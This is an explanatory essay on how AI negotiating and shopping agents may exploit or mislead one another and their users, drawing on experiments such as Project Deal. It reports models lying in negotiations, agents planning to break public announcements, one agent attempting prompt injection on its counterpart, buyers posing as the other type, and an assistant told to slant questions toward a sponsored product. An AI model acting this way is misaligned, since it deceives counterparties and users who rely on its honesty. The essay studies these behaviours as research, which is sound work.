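Gossip also gives liars an opening. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, start from an earlier finding that reputation can sustain cooperation only if

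1 − 2μ > *c*/*b*,

where μ is the chance of giving someone the wrong reputation. The left-hand side is power minus the false accusation rate when both kinds of error are equally common. If *b* is three times *c*, players can afford to be wrong up to a third of the time.

Random mistakes can stay below that limit, and earlier simulations had shown that enough rounds of honest gossip correct them. Számadó and colleagues then let players lie. Each simulation began with 100 players, of whom 80% reported honestly and 80% cooperated with good players. Out of 1,700 runs for each rule, cooperation survived in 96 under simple standing, 89 under shunning, two under scoring and none under stern judging. Raising both starting shares to 90% barely helped. Honest players repeated the lies they had heard, and since lying carried no penalty, selection did not favour honest reporters. The result therefore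 applies to gossip without consequences, and a system that checked reports or penalised false ones could do better.

### AI agents with records of past conduct

An AI agent could in principle read a long record of a counterpart's conduct before each deal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how well language models use such records. They took six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, and told each to maximise its own points in four games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, these were:

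- a public goods game, in which three players choose whether to pay into a pot that grows by half and is split equally;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price;
- a trust game, in which one player can entrust money to another, who multiplies it and may keep it all.

In repeated play, the models met the same partners every round and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation settings they met new partners each round and saw those partners' last three rounds. One version also included the records of the partners' earlier partners. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and the researchers ran every combination three times. On a scale where 0% means the payoff from universal defection and 100% the payoff from full cooperation, the models' average results were:

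| Game | Single round | Repeated play | Reputation | Reputation, with records of earlier partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% |

Reputation worked less well than repeated play in every game, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that both can support full cooperation among rational players. The records were accurate, so errors in them can't explain the gap. To tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one, an agent has to know whom its partner refused, but the models cooperated less when they had this information. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

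The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Partners without a history appeared only in the first round, before anyone had seen a defection, so some of the difference may reflect a general loss of trust as play went on. If agents in real markets behaved the same way, a seller would do better to take a new name than to build a good record.

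## When is a hard bargain exploitation?

Suppose the café could prove that it pays its roaster $8 more than other cafés pay for the same beans. The roaster might answer that its agent simply negotiated well. The café's accounts could look the same whether the agent bargained skillfully or exploited the café.

### Project Deal

Anthropic ran its Project Deal market for a week in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Sixty-nine employees in its San Francisco office volunteered, and each received a $100 budget. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

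To find out whether better agents get better deals, Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants did not know this. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that employees later exchanged the goods their agents had traded there. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

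| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Chance of a gap this large if the model made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 38% |

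The median item sold for $12 and the average was about $20, so a difference of $2.50 is not trivial. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents, although these averages cover different items. The estimated price effects may be somewhat too high because the agents chose which deals to make. If Opus was better at choosing good deals, part of the gap comes from that choice rather than from haggling.

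Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. An average near the midpoint could come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but participants' rankings of their overall results were not much clearer. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. If each had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would happen about 35% of the time.

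Noise helps explain why so few people could tell. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through an Opus seller and once through a Haiku seller, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic's significance test implies that this difference had a standard deviation of about $9 across items. By the sample-size formula, a seller would need to see about 38 items sold both ways to detect the gap reliably, but the average participant listed about eight.

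Nobody in Project Deal set an agent to exploit anyone, though some participants asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to let an AI trade for them, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. People with weaker agents did worse without noticing, but the experiment does not show whether anyone treated them unfairly.

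### Why a bad price proves little

*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, by Huang, Payne and colleagues, describes a simulated market in which two AI agents haggle over coffee beans that the seller values at $4 each and the buyer at $8. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away. Negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. Its ends are the parties' reservation prices, the worst price each should accept.

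Suppose the buyer pays $7.50. Together the two sides gain $4 by trading, and the seller gets $3.50 of that, or 88%. But if the seller had valued the beans at $7, the same price would split a gain of $1 equally. The buyer can't tell these cases apart without knowing the seller's reservation price, which the seller has good reason to keep private. An outsider judging the deal needs to know both reservation prices.

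Even when an outsider knows that the split was uneven, it could have several causes, one of which is skill. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on exercises from business-school negotiation courses. OpenAI's GPT-5 bargained over the price of a property with students who had just finished a negotiation course, and it took 60% of the joint gain on average. In a job negotiation with seven issues, the students took 54% and GPT-5 took 46%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

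Luck also affects the price. In Project Deal, a lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $35 when Haiku was. Opus asked for $60 and Haiku for $40, but Opus also had several interested buyers who bid the price up.

The loser's own agent may be at fault. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025), older models negotiated over real products such as cars and electronics. Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers' agents sold below cost. Buyers' agents with generous budgets also gave in sooner, despite instructions to get the lowest price they could.

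Sometimes a negotiator loses value that nobody else gains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated negotiations over supply contracts in which delay was costly. The AI agents reached agreement 99% of the time, but they took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational negotiators. After delay costs, the agents kept 66% of the possible joint gain, while rational negotiators would have kept 96%.

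Some of the gap may also come from pressure. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another test of AI negotiators, includes deals where the other side is in more of a hurry, to see whether agents exploit this. A sales coach might call it good technique to hold out against a hurried buyer, while the buyer might call it unfair.

A price outside the zone is stronger evidence of exploitation, since no well-informed party would agree to it. When GPT-5 played both sides of the coffee market 1,000 times, every outcome fell inside the zone. Huang and colleagues then gave the buyer thousands of manipulative strategies, many based on made-up claims. GPT-5 sellers accepted less than $4 in 0.5% of these negotiations, compared with 17.1% for sellers running on a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. A seller with a capable agent therefore has some reason to suspect exploitation if the agent sells at a loss. But such sales would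 be very rare, and any overreaching that left the price above $4 would look like an ordinary deal.

### Three standards and one bicycle

One Project Deal participant wanted to sell a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. An Opus agent asked for about $75, the buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. In another copy of the market, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Someone might say that the buyer exploited the seller at $38, or that the seller exploited the buyer at $65. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several ways to decide whether a bargain is exploitative.

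In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer judges whether a deal is exploitative by comparing its price with the one a competitive market would have produced. Where many informed buyers and sellers compete, no seller can charge one customer more because that customer is desperate or confused. On this account, a deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and both benefit. A driver stranded in a snowstorm may gladly pay $500 for a tow that normally costs $100, yet the tow-truck operator has taken advantage of the emergency. Critics object that a competitive price can itself be unfair, for example when poverty leads many workers to accept the same low wage.

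Nobody knows the competitive price of the bike. If similar bikes in similar condition sell for $50 in a busy second-hand market, the seller lost $12 in one deal and the buyer lost $15 in the other. If they sell for $65, only the $38 deal was a bad one. An office with 69 traders is too small a market to establish the competitive price. Even if we confirmed the $12 shortfall, we still wouldn't know whether the buyer's agent took advantage of a weakness or just made an offer that Haiku was too quick to accept.

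A more permissive view, popular with libertarians, is that a deal is fair if both sides freely consent and neither deceives the other. The seller's agent was open about the bike's age and condition. The buyer's agent was less straightforward, pleading that it had little money and holes in its boots, although its own advertisement had offered up to $100. Its owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, so a human reader would probably take the plea as a joke, but it is harder to know whether the seller's agent did.

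It is just as unclear whether the owners consented. They had agreed in advance to let their agents make decisions, but they never approved a particular price, and nobody had told them that some agents would be weaker than others. In a real market, a person who picks a cheap agent may know that it is weaker without knowing how much that will cost them.

The law is more permissive still. US courts can refuse to enforce a contract they find unconscionable, but they usually look for both an unfair process, such as hidden terms or no real choice, and terms that heavily favour one side. In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), a New York court ruled for buyers on welfare who had agreed to pay $900, plus credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. Neither price for the bike comes close to that. No one hid the terms, and either side could have refused. The official commentary on the Uniform Commercial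 Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every state, also says courts should not use the rule to correct for one side's superior bargaining power.

Applying Wertheimer's account to a deal therefore requires prices from other deals, while applying the consent standard requires a record of what the agents said and knew. A court needs both kinds of evidence and will intervene only when the unfairness is extreme, so it would probably not act against a roaster that overcharges by 8%.

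### The case for bargaining hard

An agent that makes concessions out of kindness gives away its client's money, in this case the café's. If the roaster's agent is equally committed to the roaster, both sides are represented, and either can reject a price that is worse for it than no deal.

Lawyers already work under a version of this arrangement. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid them from making false statements of material fact to the other side, but according to the commentary, negotiators don't ordinarily treat remarks about what a client would accept as such statements. A lawyer can therefore press hard, and even bluff about the client's limit, without breaking the rule.

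Anthropic has asked law firms for advice on the same problem. According to Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), the company wants to know how a machine can be loyal to its client without treating the other side unfairly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026) that Anthropic is studying norms for negotiations between models, including how suspicious an agent should be of its counterpart. The company has also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules.

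In September 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment in which employees gave their agents ranked lists of books they wanted, and the agents traded with each other. According to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better. Some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books lower on their owners' lists so that every participant would get one. Some owners might have approved. One Project Deal participant told Claude that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". But an owner who wanted the best available book got a less preferred one so that a colleague would also get a book.

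The argument for hard bargaining relies on each side having a capable advocate, so it is weakest when one side's agent is less capable than the other's. The side with the weaker agent can still reject a bad price, but it may not recognise one.

The café can switch to a cheaper roaster without deciding whether its current one exploited it or just bargained hard. The distinction matters when the café wants a refund or wants to warn other buyers. If buyers reported every seller that charged them a high price, they would damage the reputations of skilled negotiators as well as cheats.

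### False statements

Since prices are so ambiguous, a buyer might learn more from how the counterpart behaved. Zhu, Cui and colleagues had 13 models negotiate against each other over a job offer, a licence and the price of a service. An AI judge counted the false claims in the transcripts. Grok 4 made about 11 per 100 messages, GPT-5.2 about 34 and Gemini 3 Pro about 40. Newer models have since replaced all three.

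Most models lied more when they were haggling only over price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 23 false claims per 100 messages in the negotiations with several issues and 50 in the price negotiation, while the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6 to 47. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest this is because a negotiator who can discuss only price has to rely on claims about costs, deadlines and rival offers, which the other side can't check. Gemini 3 Pro's rate, however, fell from 48 to 24.

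Lying brought only a small advantage. In the negotiations with several issues, making one more false claim per message than the counterpart was associated with getting an extra 3.2 percentage points of the joint gain. So an agent that lied once in every message to an honest counterpart could expect about 53% of the gain instead of 50%. A buyer would need many deals to detect such a small effect in the prices, but the lies themselves are in the transcript.

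But recognising them is difficult. The judge could tell which claims were false only because it had both sides' private instructions, which a real counterpart would not have. Even with those instructions, eight AI judges agreed only weakly, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The most accurate judge, GPT-5, matched human readers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

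Also, not everyone would agree that all these lies were exploitative. The judge counted any false statement about a negotiator's own budget or alternatives as a lie, and some of those statements are bluffs that the rules for lawyers tolerate. Inventing a rule or an order from a boss is harder to defend.

Some tactics are unacceptable by almost any standard. 凤凰网 describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In one of them, an agent tried to make its counterpart reveal private information through prompt injection, inserting instructions into a message to get the other model to follow them. A buyer that finds such an attempt in a transcript has evidence of misconduct, regardless of the price it paid.

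### Broken announcements

Promises are easier to check than claims about private facts, because the other side can see whether the agent kept them. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five AI agents play six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement of what it would do, and then acted. Afterwards, all the agents saw everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs.

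In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders either a cheap or an expensive meal. Under the payoffs in the agents' instructions, a diner who orders the expensive meal gains 3.8 points, and each of the others loses 1.2. Each diner gets 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

A single agent running on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did badly among agents running on other models:

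| Group | Llama's average payoff per round | Others' average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama agent, four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama agent, four Claude Opus 4.6 agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |

One would expect these averages if the other agents always ordered the expensive meal and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

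Shi and colleagues attribute Llama's loss to the models' different understandings of announcements. When the others announced that they would order cheap, Llama tended to order cheap, as if they had committed to it. GPT and Claude acted as if announcements were just talk, even with each other. In mixed groups of GPT and Claude, both models began by announcing cheap and ordering expensive about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing expensive, and both earned exactly 2 points throughout. Llama's loss was too persistent to be chance, but if this explanation is right, it came from mismatched conventions and did not require any intention to harm Llama.

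This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. In all-Llama groups, agents broke 98% of their announcements in this game, so Llama can hardly have regarded its own announcements as binding. The private plans also make the other models' behavior look more deliberate. In the games where agents broke their word most often, their plans already included more than 90% of the breaches, though the plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. Still, if an agent plans to mislead a partner and then profits for ten rounds because the partner keeps believing it, the agent comes close to exploiting the partner's ignorance, even if it would treat anyone else the same way.

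Broken announcements are not always harmful, either. The all-Llama groups announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which earned everyone 2.99 points a round. The all-GPT groups broke their announcements almost as often, 97% of the time, but they did so by ordering expensive meals. They earned 2 points each a round. A buyer that counted broken promises would rate the two groups about the same.

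Large gaps appeared mainly in the restaurant game, where trusting the other agents directly earns them money. The gaps reached at most 0.45 points in a game about contributing to a shared fund and stayed below 0.40 in three others. The agents also could not leave the group, so Llama could not protect itself by choosing other partners. Shi and colleagues propose testing whether the mismatch persists when agents are told explicitly what an announcement means. In a market, a buyer's agent could first ask whether its counterpart's announcements are binding. If the counterpart said yes and then broke one, it could no longer blame a difference in conventions.

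## How can a counterpart mislead without saying anything false?

A sales agent can mislead a buyer without lying, for example by praising a van's new tyres and leaving out its failing gearbox. A judge that counts only false statements, like the AI judge Zhu and colleagues used in *PieArena*, would miss this.

### Why silence should give the seller away

Economists have argued that this trick should fail. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can report or conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them, perhaps because buyers can check them or because the law punishes false advertising. Sanford Grossman independently reached the same conclusion that year.

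Suppose a van's gearbox is equally likely to be good, worn or failing, which makes the van worth $9,000, $6,000 or $3,000. The seller knows which it is and has a mechanic's report to prove it. Buyers pay whatever they expect the van to be worth.

1. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, $6,000. The owner of a $9,000 van does better by showing the report.
2. Buyers then realise that a silent seller's gearbox is either worn or failing. They will pay only $4,500, so the owner of a $6,000 van shows the report too.
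3. Only sellers with failing gearboxes still have a reason to keep quiet, so buyers pay a silent seller $3,000.

Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that a seller withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, so the seller's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom says this holds when communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding.

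### Why silence works anyway

The seller may not know the state of the gearbox. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, credits Verrecchia (1983) and Dye (1985) with explaining how sellers can reveal good news and hide bad news. In Dye's version, buyers don't know whether the seller has any news.

Suppose only half of van sellers have had the gearbox tested, and buyers can't tell which half. Tested sellers show their reports if the gearbox is good or worn and say nothing if it is failing. Sellers without a report also say nothing, and they make up three in four of the silent sellers, so buyers pay a silent seller $5,250. A seller that knows its gearbox is failing gets $2,250 more than the van is worth, while a seller without a report gets $750 less than its van is worth on average. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same effect with tests that are sometimes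 inconclusive. The seller of a poor product says nothing, and buyers can believe it has no clear result to show.

Half of the sellers with failing gearboxes knew about the fault and half did not, and all of them kept quiet. Even after the gearbox breaks and a mechanic confirms that it was already failing on the day of the sale, a buyer who accuses the seller of hiding the fault has only a 50% chance of being right.

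Sellers may also stay silent because proof costs too much. Suppose every seller knows the state of its gearbox, but buyers trust only an independent inspection that costs the seller $2,000. The owner of a $6,000 van would clear $4,000 by proving its condition, but buyers would pay a silent seller $4,500 at the second step, so the owner stays silent. The unravelling stops there, and failing vans also sell for $4,500.

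Buyers are also too trusting when a seller leaves information out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they weren't told, at least without repeated feedback. Someone who buys a van every ten years gets little feedback, while an AI agent that buys thousands of things could get plenty, but only if someone tells it how the purchases turned out.

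A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A developer could instruct a buyer's agent to assume the worst whenever a seller says nothing. But if half of sellers really don't know, an agent that offers every silent seller $3,000 will fail to buy many vans worth more than that.

### How often AI agents withhold

AI negotiators withhold far more often than they lie, at least about the fact that matters most in the simulated supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. The buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low, and the seller did not. A buyer with high demand has a reason to hide it, because the seller could use it to claim more of the profit. An AI model labelled each of the buyers' messages by what it revealed about demand:

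| Buyer's actual demand | Told the truth, directly or by implication | Withheld | Posed as the other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 48.2% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
| Low | 52.1% | 46.5% | 1.4% |

Buyers with high demand withheld information about 12 times as often as they posed as low-demand buyers. Buyers with low demand had less to hide but withheld almost as often, so an uninformative message was only weak evidence of high demand, contrary to the unravelling argument. A seller that initially put the chance of high demand at 50% should raise it to only about 51% after one such message.

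Measuring deception from the messages alone also understates it. The labelling model flagged high-demand buyers for posing as low-demand ones in 4.0% of turns when given only the messages, and in 13.8% when also given the buyers' private reasoning. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two labelling tasks. Across all buyers, the most capable models posed in 11.1% of turns and the least capable in 4.5%.

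Private information does not always help the agent that has it. *Used Car Salesbots* (2026) reports that better-informed AI bargainers made softer opening offers and conceded more, so they did not get better prices.

### What one sentence can cost

Agents often have good reason to withhold information. *Faithful Delegates* (Liu, 2026) measured what a principal loses when its agent reveals too much. In the paper's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an agent negotiates refunds, medical bills, rents and private sales for a simulated principal. If the agent reveals the worst terms its principal would accept, the scripted counterparty offers those terms and does not change its offer.

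Liu scored deals on a scale where 0 is a deal at the principal's limit and 1 is the best result a faithful agent could get. A simple rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else about the agent's strategy, the average fell to 0.00. Liu also added such a sentence to the first message from each of two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. In negotiations that reached a deal with or without the sentence, and where the model had not already revealed the limit, adding it lowered the score by about 0.3.

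Many models revealed the limit without Liu's help. Among 17 models that anyone can download, this happened in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Even the best-scoring model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, once asked an internet provider for a $165 credit, added that its client would file a complaint if they could not agree on at least $145, and got $145.

These costs are close to a worst case, because current AI counterparties often fail to exploit a limit they know. Liu also did not test the largest models. However, an agent can reveal its limit through the pattern of its offers, which the test does not score.

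### Misleading by asking

An assistant can also mislead a shopper through its choice of questions. In selective elicitation, it asks about the attribute on which a favoured product excels and never about the one on which a rival is better. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones that have the same battery life. Pair B is much more comfortable, while pair A is much better on a feature the assistant doesn't mention. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two shoppers truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant recommends B to both.

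| | Weight on the unmentioned feature | Weight on comfort | Weight on battery life | Value of A to this shopper | Value of B to this shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper 1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Shopper 2 | 22% | 68% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.80 |

B is right for one shopper and wrong for the other, but the two conversations are identical, so a reader of the transcript can't tell whether the recommendation did any harm.

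Li tested the effect in 40 simulated shopping tasks, each with two products, one of them sponsored. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked one question, and a simulated shopper answered it honestly. In a separate session, the same model then recommended a product without knowing which one was sponsored. Li varied only the instructions for the question:

| Instruction | Sponsored product chosen | Average change in value to the shopper |
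|---|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% | (baseline) |
| The platform benefits from one product, but stay helpful | 40% | None |
| Ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit its rival's | 70% | −0.055 |

The slanted questions made 12 of the 40 choices worse and none better. Shoppers lost 0.18 on average in those 12, compared with 0.24 for the wrong headphones. Li got almost the same result after replacing the recommending model with a fixed statistical rule, so the harm came from the question and not from poor reasoning about the answer.

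An AI judge reviewed 20 of the slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, including five in which the shopper lost more than 0.05. But all 20 failed when the judge assessed whether the question had covered the main trade-off between the products.

Li invented the shoppers' preferences and built every product category from the same template. The questioner did harm only when Li explicitly told it to leave out the rival's strength, so the experiment is not evidence that shopping assistants do this in practice.

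Asking one more neutral question removed nearly all of the loss. A buyer's agent could also list everything its principal cares about before the assistant asks. But a seller can use that information too. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, analyse sellers that learn a customer's preferences and then decide which facts to present. Both sides can benefit, depending on how much sellers compete, whether customers are wary, and whether sellers can set a different price for each customer.

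### Loyal to one side, unfair to the other

Liu's test is based on five duties that a human agent owes its principal under US law: loyalty, staying within its authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. In Liu's version, candour also forbids false claims to the other side, but none of the five duties requires the agent to volunteer facts that would help that side.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, argue that the usual goals of making AI helpful, harmless and honest do not settle how much an agent should reveal. If a seller asks how flexible a buyer is on price, a frank answer from the buyer's agent is honest and helpful, but it weakens the buyer's position. In one simulated rental negotiation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget. The researchers trained small models against a simulated opponent that tried to reconstruct private facts from each reply, which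 reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues want agents to protect facts whose disclosure may benefit the other side. These include a buyer's budget, but also a seller's failing gearbox. The same training that protects a buyer from exploitation could therefore make a seller's agent better at exploiting buyers. To address this, they discuss truthfulness and the precedence of legal obligations as limits on what an agent may withhold. Loyalty to the seller doesn't justify hiding the gearbox fault if the law requires disclosure, but where it doesn't, the agent still faces a conflict between serving the seller and not exploiting the buyer.

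US courts have treated some omissions as fair and others as wrongful. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a tobacco buyer in New Orleans had early news that peace with Britain would soon raise the price. The US Supreme Court held that he had no duty to tell the seller. In *Obde v. Schlemeyer* (1960), the Washington State Supreme Court held that sellers who knew of termites in an apartment house should have told the buyers, even though the buyers had not asked.

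One argument against a broad duty to disclose is that it discourages people from finding things out. If van owners had to reveal every test result, they would get $6,000 on average whether or not they tested, so they would have no reason to pay for a test. If they are allowed to hide bad results, and half of sellers have reports, testing raises the expected price from $5,250 to $6,750. But owners gain this only because they can pass off failing gearboxes as untested ones. If every seller had to test, none could claim ignorance, though for cheap goods the test might cost more than it saved.

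### Proving an omission

*What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classified 29,480 short clips from films and social-deduction games by how the speaker handled information. Speakers selectively withheld something in 18% of the clips and fabricated something in 10%. To classify a clip, AI annotators had to establish the underlying facts, what the speaker knew, what an honest speaker would have been expected to disclose, and how the response related to these. They used the full video and independent evidence such as a screenplay, because similar clips can come from very different situations.

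A buyer who suspects an omission needs the same evidence. A mechanic can establish the facts after the gearbox fails, but the rest of the evidence is much easier to gather if the buyer or the marketplace prepares before the sale.

A marketplace could list the facts that every seller must state, such as known faults and past accidents. A seller that leaves out a listed fact breaks a rule, and nobody has to argue about what an honest seller would have mentioned.

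Where no such list exists, the buyer's agent can ask whether the seller or the van's owner knows of any mechanical fault, and keep a record of the answer. A seller that knows about the gearbox must then disclose it, lie or dodge the question. The buyer's agent will see a dodge immediately, and the buyer may be able to prove a lie later. This comes closer to Milgrom's condition that buyers can detect withholding. Asking takes an AI agent almost no effort, so it can put the same questions to every seller, but it can't ask about a danger that neither it nor its principal has thought of.

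Knowledge is the hardest part to prove. It is easier to prove for a software agent than for a human salesperson, because the operator can log every document the agent receives. If the mechanic's report was in the sales agent's input before the sale, the seller can't plausibly claim that it had no information about the fault. But the seller usually controls the log. An owner could also keep the report from its own agent, which would then truthfully say that it knows of no faults, so the buyer should ask what the owner knows as well as what the agent knows.

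Selective elicitation requires a different kind of proof, because the misleading party may know nothing that the shopper couldn't look up. One incomplete question could be an accident. If an assistant picks two of three attributes to ask about at random, it will omit the rival product's main strength a third of the time, but the chance of doing so in all of five conversations is only 0.4%. Running this test requires the five transcripts and knowledge of which product the assistant favoured each time. Even then, the assistant might innocently ask about the features most shoppers mention.

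### An intermediary that hears both sides

Each side might be willing to tell a neutral third party what it won't tell its counterpart. An information fiduciary is someone who receives confidential information and must not use it against the person who provided it. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as information fiduciaries. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company can't be loyal to its users when it also owes loyalty to its shareholders. Andrew Tuch replied that the law already governs people who owe duties to several parties at once.

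In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested an AI model in this role. They paired 344 people online to negotiate the sale of a web domain. In one group, after a pair had reached a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a new agreement, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the group without an intermediary. Some of the difference may come from the attention of being interviewed, since the other group had no interview.

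Timing helps explain why people might confide in a counterpart. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, which may lead to a faster handover. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment in which suppliers knew which location the buyer would prefer. Before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended that location, while 94% of winners did so afterwards.

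For the same reason, this intermediary offers little protection against exploitation. It left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added terms such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. If the buyer had overpaid, the new agreement would usually leave the overcharge in place. The failing gearbox would also stay hidden, because a seller that admitted the fault after the sale would risk a claim for compensation.

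An intermediary that interviewed both sides before the sale could do more, but sellers would have less reason to be open with it. If it knew about the gearbox and advised the buyer against the deal, the buyer would guess something was wrong even without being told why. It would also have a record of what the seller knew and when, evidence that buyers usually lack. If buyers could use that record in a dispute, sellers with something to hide would stop confiding in the intermediary.

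## Why do hidden fees and unneeded services go unnoticed?

Suppose the café's espresso machine breaks down and a repair firm sends a bill for $310. Of this, $30 is a call-out fee that the firm mentions on page four of its terms, and $280 is for a new pump. The café could have found the fee before it booked the repair. It can't as easily check whether the machine needed a new pump or got one. The machine would work again even if the firm had only replaced a worn seal and billed for a pump, or had fitted a pump when the machine only needed a seal.

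### Fees that buyers could find

Competition can fail to drive out hidden fees, even though an honest seller might be expected to win customers by exposing them. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* explains why, using the example of printer ink. Firms can gain by hiding a high ink price because some buyers never think about the ink. If every buyer assumed that an unadvertised ink price must be high, firms would gain nothing by hiding it.

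Suppose a printer costs $100 to make, and firms sell ink for it at $40 above cost. Half of buyers don't think about ink and pay the $40. The rest buy ink elsewhere, which takes extra effort equivalent to $10. Firms make an average of $20 per customer on ink, so competition pushes the price of the printer down to $80.

An honest firm that charges $100 for a printer and sells ink at cost can't compete with a rival that charges $80 and marks up its ink. Buyers who are unaware of the markup choose the $80 printer because it looks cheaper. Aware buyers also choose it, because it costs them only $90 including the effort of getting ink elsewhere. Advertising the markup doesn't help the honest firm, because unaware buyers who learn about it will do the same. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

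The sellers in Huang and Xiao's simulated car-rental market set prices in much the same way. An AI agent that read every term could avoid the extra charges, and its principal would benefit from the low advertised price, but that would not make the seller honest. In the printer example, aware buyers start to prefer the honest firm only when fewer than a quarter of buyers are unaware.

Other fees are mandatory, but the seller reveals them late, a practice called drip pricing. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed a test of it on StubHub, a site for reselling event tickets. In August 2015, the site randomly divided several million US visitors into two groups. One group saw full prices from the start, while the other didn't see StubHub's fee of about 15% until checkout.

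People who saw the fee late were 14% more likely to buy and spent 21% more, according to Blake and colleagues. These figures imply that the average purchase was about 6% larger. At least 28% of the extra revenue came from people choosing more expensive tickets.

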